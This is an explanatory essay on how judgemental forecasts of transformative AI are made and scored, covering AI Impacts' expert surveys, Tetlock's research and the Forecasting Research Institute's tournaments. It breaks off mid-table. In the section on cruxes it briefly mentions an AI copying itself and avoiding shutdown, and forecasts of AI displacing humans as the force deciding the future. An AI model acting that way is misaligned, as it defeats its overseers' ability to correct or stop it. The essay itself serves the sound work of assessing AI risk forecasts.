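# Judgemental forecasts of transformative AI: how they are made, how accurate they have been, and how to judge the ones that matter for their influence

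## What a judgemental forecast of AI is, and the ways it can be good

A judgemental forecast rests on a person's weighing of evidence rather than on a statistical model alone. Most judgemental forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) concern when machines will match people at most kinds of work, and what good or harm would follow. Researchers gather these forecasts through surveys, expert panels and tournaments, while other authors publish their own as dates, probabilities or stories about the coming years. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argue in *Forecasting AI Progress* that reducing uncertainty about timing would help governments and large organisations make decisions, and help researchers on AI safety and governance set priorities.

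Judgemental forecasting is usually contrasted with statistical forecasting, in which an analyst fits a mathematical model to data. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a business that wants to know whether a building will gain value next year. The business can build a model from recent prices of similar properties. If a newspaper then reports that the foundations of a neighbouring building are shifting, anyone can see that this is bad for the price. But the news is hard to put into a form the model can use, so the business uses judgement to account for it.

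Some questions about AI need little judgement. In the 1995 edition of their textbook, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They had thirty years of ratings for chess programs and a human champion rated on the same scale. For general machine intelligence, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no metric of progress in 2020. Measures of AI capabilities have improved since then, but forecasters still have to judge what score would amount to general intelligence and whether the trend will hold until a system reaches it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that there are "no established methods" of making such judgements well. They recommend combining several noisy sources,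 including trends, comparisons with similar past events, economic models and expert opinion.

### The events that people forecast

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy introduced the term in a 2016 post, *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, for future AI that would change society at least as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adds that the change would happen much faster than those revolutions did. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who met the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". The definition comes with examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial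 Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious how such an advance would amount to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people across most cognitive work. AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* distinguishes AGI, which is defined by its abilities, from transformative AI, which is defined by its effects. Authors set different thresholds for AGI, so a forecast date for it means little without the definition used.

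Grace and colleagues, who run surveys for the research group AI Impacts, ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They must also consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive before any employer had bought it. One person can, without contradiction, give an early date for AGI, a later one for HLMI and an even later one for transformative AI.

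### What events can check, and when

Forecasts about AI differ greatly in how far anyone can test them. The easiest to test are questions that resolve within a few years, meaning that a stated rule settles them once the outcome is known. Writing such a rule takes care. For example, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 50% chance that, by 2028, AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch. The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. A public demonstration would settle the question, but if no laboratory tries, an observer in 2028 will again have to rely on judgement.

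Probabilities about distant or contested events are much harder to test. The same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. No one can score that forecast for decades, and people may still dispute in 2047 whether machines do "every task" better. Even a clear outcome would be little evidence of the forecast's accuracy, since a 50% chance is compatible with HLMI arriving by then or not. Only a long run of similar forecasts could show whether events the forecaster gives a 50% chance happen about half the time, and transformative AI will arrive at most once.

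A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could go. Gruetzemacher and colleagues class scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, separate from both statistical and judgemental forecasting. A scenario often makes no single claim that an event could settle, though it may contain dozens of statements that a reader can check one by one. The full scenario can be unlikely even when each step is likely. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A scenario that fails as a whole can still have described most of its steps well, and its author may have claimed only that it was possible.

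### Calibration and scoring rules

When questions do resolve, one standard way to grade the forecasts is by their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a probability of *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells the residents nothing new. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) therefore pairs calibration with sharpness, the degree to which forecasts concentrate on particular outcomes. It presents the view that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

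A scoring rule summarises performance in one number. Let *p* be the stated probability and *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)². Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.
- Logarithmic score = ln *p* if the event happens, and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Higher is better: 0 is perfect, and there is no lower limit.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what he or she believes, and by no other report. (Gneiting and Raftery write the Brier score as a reward, minus twice the squared gap, so in their paper a higher number is better.)

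A small example shows why honesty pays. A forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, and considers what to report. Writing *q* for the belief and *r* for the report, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), which is the uncertainty of the event itself. The term (*r* − *q*)² penalises misreporting and is zero only when *r* = *q*. The table gives the expected scores for four possible reports. The last column uses a rule that looks just as reasonable, the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, where lower is again better.

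| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | **0.21** | **−0.61** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | **0.30** |

Under the plain gap, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. A tournament that used it would train its participants to exaggerate.

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared a wide variety of strictly proper rules on forecasts of world events and found that conclusions vary greatly with the rule. The rules differ most near 0% and 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the disaster happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Gneiting and Raftery connect this to decisions in which the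 two possible mistakes are acting needlessly and failing to act. The Brier score gives equal weight to every ratio between the harms of these mistakes, whereas the logarithmic score gives extra weight to cases in which one is far worse than the other. This is a reason to look at both scores when judging forecasts of catastrophe.

This assumes that forecasters want a good score and will live to receive it. Someone who cares more about publicity has no reason to give the forecast with the best expected score, and a question about 2047 gives today's forecasters very little incentive because it won't be scored for so long.

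### Tetlock's research on experts and superforecasters

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of human forecasts in world affairs comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues. According to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent Cold War analysts disagreed about almost everything, and he began to collect predictions that could be checked against events. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability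 to give higher probabilities to the things that happen.

The experts did poorly. Events they were 90% confident would happen did so about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton). Simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past were more accurate than the experts. Those Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, did better than those he called hedgehogs, who explained events through one big idea.

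The popular summary, that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, goes too far. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the answer options narrow. This makes random guessing look better than it is, because nobody could lose points by predicting absurd economic growth. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) also concede that the experts took part anonymously, without public winners or losers, so the study measured how they typically perform and not how well they could do if they tried.

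From 2011 to 2013, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament. Five teams competed on more than 200 questions, from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes in the East China Sea, and IARPA ranked them by Brier score. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best methods of pooling forecasts beat by 60% the simple average of a control group whose members worked alone and without training. Tetlock and colleagues attribute about 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them against common biases, and having them work in teams or prediction markets, and another 35% to better statistical pooling.

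Each year the project also moved its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams and named them superforecasters. Their scores did not drift back towards the average, although sceptics had expected their luck to run out. In the second year, their pooled forecasts beat the targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. It is unclear how much of this was due to talent, since the superforecasters also had strong teammates and a flattering title. Alur and colleagues add that this kind of skill does not necessarily carry over from one subject to another.

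The time range matters most for AI. A tournament can score only questions that close while it runs, so the evidence from 2011 to 2013 covers forecasts of three years at most. A forecast made in 2023 about 2047 covers 24 years, at least eight times as long. The habits of a good short-range forecaster may help over that span, but we can't tell from this evidence.

Superforecasters are also far from perfect. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), of which Tetlock is president, runs an index on which being certain and right every time scores 100 and answering "50%" to everything scores 50. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and ordinary people score 62.8. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, but they answered different questions from those the superforecasters faced in 2024, and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment.

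### Murphy's kinds of goodness, and influence

Scores of this kind measure only part of what people want from a forecast. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993), a paper from meteorology, distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes, quality is the match between forecasts and events, and value is the benefit decision-makers gain from using the forecast.

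Consistency is the only one of these that the forecaster fully controls, but it is hard for anyone else to confirm. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) graded 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City in detail but could not assess consistency, because they had no access to the forecasters' private judgements. Strictly proper scoring is meant to encourage consistency indirectly, by giving forecasters an incentive to report what they believe.

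A forecast's quality and its value can differ. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. In the opposite case, a model predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts each one in the wrong spot. Its forecast scores badly but may be very useful to someone who has to write the public forecast. Murphy noted that higher quality on a single measure does not always bring more value. Value can also conflict with consistency. Where missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, the working group accepts that deliberate over-forecasting may be justified. It is safer for forecasters to report the probability they actually believe and for the airport to act even when that probability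 is low, so that other users can still rely on the forecast.

Making a forecast can also be useful, even before anyone reads it. Harford argues that a good scenario exercise is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through an uncertain future together.

To assess forecasts of AI, we also need a fourth property, influence, which is the difference a forecast makes to what people believe or do, whether or not it is accurate. Murphy wrote that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain value by influencing the decisions of their users (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*). A forecast therefore needs some influence to have value in Murphy's sense, but an influential forecast can also do harm, for example if a ministry reads a confident but mistaken date for AGI and spends its budget on the wrong preparations.

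A forecast can be influential without being of high quality, because audiences do not select for accuracy. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that a broadcaster choosing between a guest with a vivid story of a coming coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects the status quo to continue will pick the first. He also said that the confident guests are, on average, worse forecasters. An influential forecast can be inconsistent with its author's beliefs too, because some forecasters want to influence what their audience does. A writer who privately gives a catastrophe a 10% chance may publish 40% in the hope that somebody will act, and outsiders cannot reliably detect this.

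A forecast of AI differs from a weather forecast in that it may go untested for decades and can affect what it predicts. It influences people at once, and those who believe it can bring the event about or prevent it before the forecast is tested. In 2026, a reader of the HLMI survey can already look for the effects of its date of 2047 on budgets, careers and laws, but must wait another 21 years to learn whether the date was accurate.

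## How surveys of AI researchers turn answers into a date

The date of 2047 comes from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. The survey team calculated the date from thousands of short answers, and it is not what a typical researcher answered. Some choices in the calculation and the wording of the questions move it by decades.

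### Who receives the survey and who answers

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but about 1,600 of those addresses did not work. Of the people they could reach, 2,778 (15%) replied. The 2022 round drew only on NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people (17%) replied.

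To raise the response rate, the team first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied much more often, so the team then made the offer to everyone. It also sent an announcement beforehand and several reminders afterwards. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which Grace wrote, this description is deliberately vague so that people can't decide whether to take part based on the survey's questions about risk.

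The team put most questions to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. The 2047 date is based on the 1,714 usable answers to the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not on all 2,778 respondents.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, get each format and keep it for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, the researchers ask in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they ask how likely HLMI is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Questions about other milestones use 10, 20 and 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that rounds stay comparable.

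The team then cleaned the data. If someone typed "2033" where the question asked for a number of years, the team changed it to 10. It threw out answers that were incomplete or had no numbers, and those in which the probability of having reached a milestone fell over time, which is impossible. In 2023 these exclusions removed about 8% of the answers on milestones.

Three points are not enough to say what a person thinks about every year, so Grace and colleagues fit a curve to them. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% and climb towards 100%, quickly or slowly depending on two numbers, the shape *k* and the scale *θ*. For *k* = 2, the probability that HLMI is feasible within *t* years is

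*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) e^(−*t*/*θ*).

A computer picks the *k* and *θ* that bring the curve closest to the person's three points. The team then averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The date it reports is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

Ana, Ben and Chloe are invented respondents. Ana and Ben get the fixed-probabilities format. For a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, Ana answers 3, 10 and 23 years, and Ben answers 10, 30 and 70. Chloe gets the fixed-years format and gives HLMI a 2% chance within 10 years, 6% within 20 and 19% within 40. Gamma curves with *k* = 2 fit all three sets of answers well, with *θ* = 6 for Ana, 18 for Ben and 50 for Chloe.

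| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 2% | 21% |
| **27.5** | 94% | 45% | 11% | **50%** |
| 40 | 99% | 65% | 19% | 61% |
| 84 | 100% | 95% | 50% | 82% |

The survey would report that these three people expect HLMI in 27.5 years, although none of them gave that figure. Other reasonable methods give different dates. The mean of their personal 50% dates (10, 30 and 84 years) is 41 years, and the median is 30.

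Averaging curves limits the effect of extreme answers. Suppose Chloe were replaced by someone who answered "never" throughout. Grace and colleagues enter "never" as 100 million years, so a mean of dates would be absurdly late, but the averaged curve would still reach 50% after 32 years, only 4.5 years later than before. The drawback is that the method takes almost no account of how late the late answers are.

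Chloe never gave a date for a 50% chance. The formula produced the figure of 84 years by extending her answers about the next 40 years to more than twice that distance. This extrapolation makes no difference here, because the average reaches 50% at 27.5 years, well within the 40 years her answers covered. It matters more when the average reaches 50% later than any year in the question.

### 2047 or 2116

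Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", which they define as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, respondents were to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 774 people who answered gave a 50% chance only by 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for HLMI, even though the two questions look almost equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

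Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They point out that the questions differ in more than the definition. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Before the occupation question, respondents also had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest case may well give a later date for all occupations. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have given the date when employers would replace their staff, despite being told not to.

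Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, though it would not be hard. For example, the next round could give the assumption about undisrupted science to half of the people who get the occupation question, and leave out the preliminary questions for a random half.

The method of calculation probably makes the gap look larger, and the 50% date for full automation is much less reliable than the one for HLMI. The two averaged curves are only ten years apart at the 10% mark, which HLMI reaches in 2027 and full automation in 2037. From there, the HLMI curve takes 20 years to reach 50%, while the full automation curve takes 79. That is a rise of about half a percentage point a year, so if respondents had been five points more confident about full automation, its 50% date would have come roughly ten years sooner. The fixed-years questions go no further than 50 years ahead. Half of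 the respondents therefore gave no probability for any date after 2073, and their contribution to the figure of 2116 comes from the gamma formula.

The choice between the two formats also has a large effect. In 2023, people given fixed probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away (about 2040), and people given fixed years put it 34 years away (about 2057). The formula does not explain this gap, since 34 years lies within the 40 that the question covers. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know which format produces more accurate answers, so they give both equal weight. This is fair, but it means that the 2047 date partly depends on the decision to split respondents half and half.

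The team also estimated a date in a third way. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extended that rate into the future. The median result was 19 years, close to the HLMI answer and far from the answer about occupations. However, this calculation covers one area at a time and does not account for any acceleration.

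The largest framing effect in this literature concerns the risk of extinction. As AI Impacts describes it, Karger and colleagues (2023) gave some members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way. The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it does not show which of them mattered.

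Grace doubts that her respondents meant a tiny number when they gave 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of such machines also give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from other researchers. These are good arguments, but asking the "1 in X" question in her survey of AI researchers would be a more direct test, and nobody has done it. The effect probably matters less for dates, since most people do not think HLMI within a few decades is as unlikely as being struck by lightning.

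Most readers see none of this. AI Impacts mentioned in its summary of the results that the two questions "got very different answers", but VentureBeat's headline gave only one of those answers, a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years.

### The dates from 2012 to 2024

An earlier poll gave a date close to today's. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016) reports a median answer of a 50% chance by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace and colleagues' first survey, in 2016, gave a later date, 2061, but "every task" and "better and more cheaply" set a much higher bar than "most professions" and "a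 typical human", so the later date doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic.

The four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI are easier to compare with each other, since the questions have hardly changed.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | HLMI, 50% | Full automation, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
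| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figure for 2022 was originally 2059. The team changed it to 2060 after improving its code and data cleaning, and some articles still give the older number.

Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Whether researchers seemed more bullish in 2022 therefore depended on which date was used. Both dates have moved earlier in each round since then.

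The big change came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider choice of venues in 2023 does not seem to explain it. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only venues in the 2022 round, had very similar opinions to everyone else. Oddly, expectations for specific tasks barely changed. The dates for the 32 tasks included in both surveys, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Perhaps the events of 2023 changed people's general sense of how fast AI was moving more than their view of any particular task.

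AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the fourth round. The table's dates for that round come from a press report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), not from the survey paper. According to Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

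These researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out 21 months later, in September 2026. The 2023 round appeared as a preprint after only three months and in a journal in October 2025, two years after the fieldwork. AI Impacts described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in an FAQ published on 31 October 2025, but they took most of another year to appear.

Portfolio remarks that the age of the data does not make it less important. That may be true of the finding that many researchers take extreme risks seriously, which has been stable since 2016, but it is harder to accept for the date. The HLMI forecast once moved by 13 years in 14 months, so it could have moved by a decade or more during a delay of 21 months. An article from autumn 2026 that gives the date as "2042" is reporting what researchers thought before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

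There is little data on how far the HLMI date has moved since 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is very small, and its definition of AGI requires only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, so it can't be used to measure the change in the HLMI date.

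### Non-response

Critics most often object that 85% of the researchers did not reply in 2023, and 90% did not in 2024. In January 2024, a reader of the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about risks from AI, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently from those who replied.

AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with about 10% expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. The forum reader had already rejected this defence, and was right to, because if most large surveys have low response rates, most of them may be biased.

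Grace's other replies are better. In 2023, 2,778 people answered the survey, 492 opened it and left without answering anything, and 95% of those who started reached the end. If questions about extinction put people off, more should have left on reaching them. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about extinction. Their median probability for extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

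This is strong evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5% figure. It is much weaker evidence about the date, since somebody can expect HLMI soon without worrying about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make the date too early.

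Two other known biases probably work in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did reply expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. Portfolio also reports the survey team's view that the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If their staff share the expectations of their chief executives, who predict much faster progress than most experts, adding them would make the forecast date earlier. Nobody knows whether the biases cancel out. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently, which would measure part of the problem.

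### Forecasting skill and unstable answers

Even a survey that everyone answered would show only what AI researchers believe, and they may be bad at forecasting. Grace and colleagues largely concede this. Their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and Tetlock's research gives little reason to expect specialists to forecast their own subject well. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. The answers also differ so much that most must be wrong by a wide margin. Respondents do not seem to realise how much they disagree, as just 10% thought they differed "a lot" from the typical researcher on the timing of HLMI.

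The average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate if people's errors are independent, because guesses that are too early offset those that are too late. Averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares. The format of the question moved the whole group's answers by 17 years, and asking more people would not have reduced that shift. A larger sample can also be misleading. The margin of error around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people had answered, not because they agreed more.

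Grace also replies that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology or hurry it along is already betting on some view of the future, and she thinks the stated guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. In AI Impacts' FAQ she calls the researchers' guesses "rough estimates" and says that the best response is often to study the issue more carefully rather than act on the exact numbers. Her argument is convincing against people who would ignore experts altogether, but it does not show that AI researchers are the right experts to ask. Some of the survey's nearer milestones can now be checked against events.

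The instability of the answers makes the date less reliable than the trend, because the same distortions are present in every round. Grace and colleagues respond by asking questions in several ways, combining the results and reporting how much they differ. This is honest, but a reader who wants to know when to expect HLMI still has to choose between 2040, 2057 and, if occupations are the better question, 2116. Researchers clearly came to expect HLMI earlier, whichever way the team asked them. In 2023, HLMI was 34 years away even under the fixed-years format, which gives the later dates, compared with 37 years under both formats combined in 2022.

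## How panels and tournaments question forecasters and score answers with no outcome yet

Researchers who took the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI each spent about 15 minutes on it, discussed the questions with nobody, and had no reward for being right. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead rewards forecasters for accuracy, asks them to write down their reasons, and either has them argue for months or questions the same people repeatedly. That ought to produce more careful answers. But no one yet knows what will happen by 2050 or 2100, so FRI has had to base rewards for forecasts about those years on something other than the outcome.

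### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, estimated the chance that by 2100 AI, nuclear weapons or disease would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, or all of it. According to the recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, there would also be questions about the next three years and the next ten. FRI plans to use these questions to find out whether the people most accurate about 2024 are also most accurate about 2030 and 2050.

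The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They compared forecasts and could change their own.
3. FRI merged these into mixed teams, in which each side tried to persuade the other.
4. Each team read the written arguments of another team, and members gave their final forecasts.

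FRI could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For the rest, it offered bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts well and writing persuasive explanations. The recruitment post said that explanations should move readers "in the right direction", so persuading people of a bad forecast was not supposed to earn a bonus. But nobody can yet tell which direction is right for a question about 2100.

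The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at about 3%. Participants who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that part of the gap has little to do with AI.

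Months of argument barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if forecasters weighed each new argument impartially. They think it more likely that people look for support for what they already believe, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In their data, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is good evidence about how these participants reasoned, but it does not show whose forecast for 2100 is better.

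Participants also blamed the format. In the comments under FRI's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for teammates to respond, by which time they had forgotten most of the details. Another said they had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and wished for calls instead.

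The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who were willing to debate human extinction with strangers for four months may well have been more worried about it than colleagues who were not. The figure of 3% is therefore weak evidence about what AI experts in general believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on short-range questions, so those results do not settle which group to believe.

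### Eight weeks on one disagreement

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again under better conditions. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which it asked 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to work out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

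Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Between the start and the end, the median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

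The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics and the concerned group could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between them. They also largely agreed that powerful AI will come, so that does not explain the gap either. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

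They disagreed much more about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought it would be hard for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and expected society to respond better to the danger. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very unhappy.

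FRI traces much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned would worry less if it didn't. But FRI calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, so most of the disagreement is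 likely to last well beyond 2030.

One highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. FRI thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new information. That is sensible for any one person, but if everyone waits for their peers, a group can keep a mistaken forecast for a long time.

FRI chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so 20% and 0.12% do not estimate what experts and superforecasters in general think. They also disagreed less in practice than those figures suggest. One sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die, because both were far too high.

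### Three ways to pool forecasts

A group's forecast is usually published as one number, and the rule used to combine the answers can matter as much as who gave them. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%.

- The median is the middle forecast, 10%.
- The mean is (1 + 10 + 50)/3, or about 20%.
- The geometric mean of odds requires one more step. Odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so the three forecasts become 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 0.00112, and its cube root is 0.104. Turned back into a probability, 0.104/1.104, this is about 9%.

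The rules react differently when one person changes his or her mind.

| Three forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
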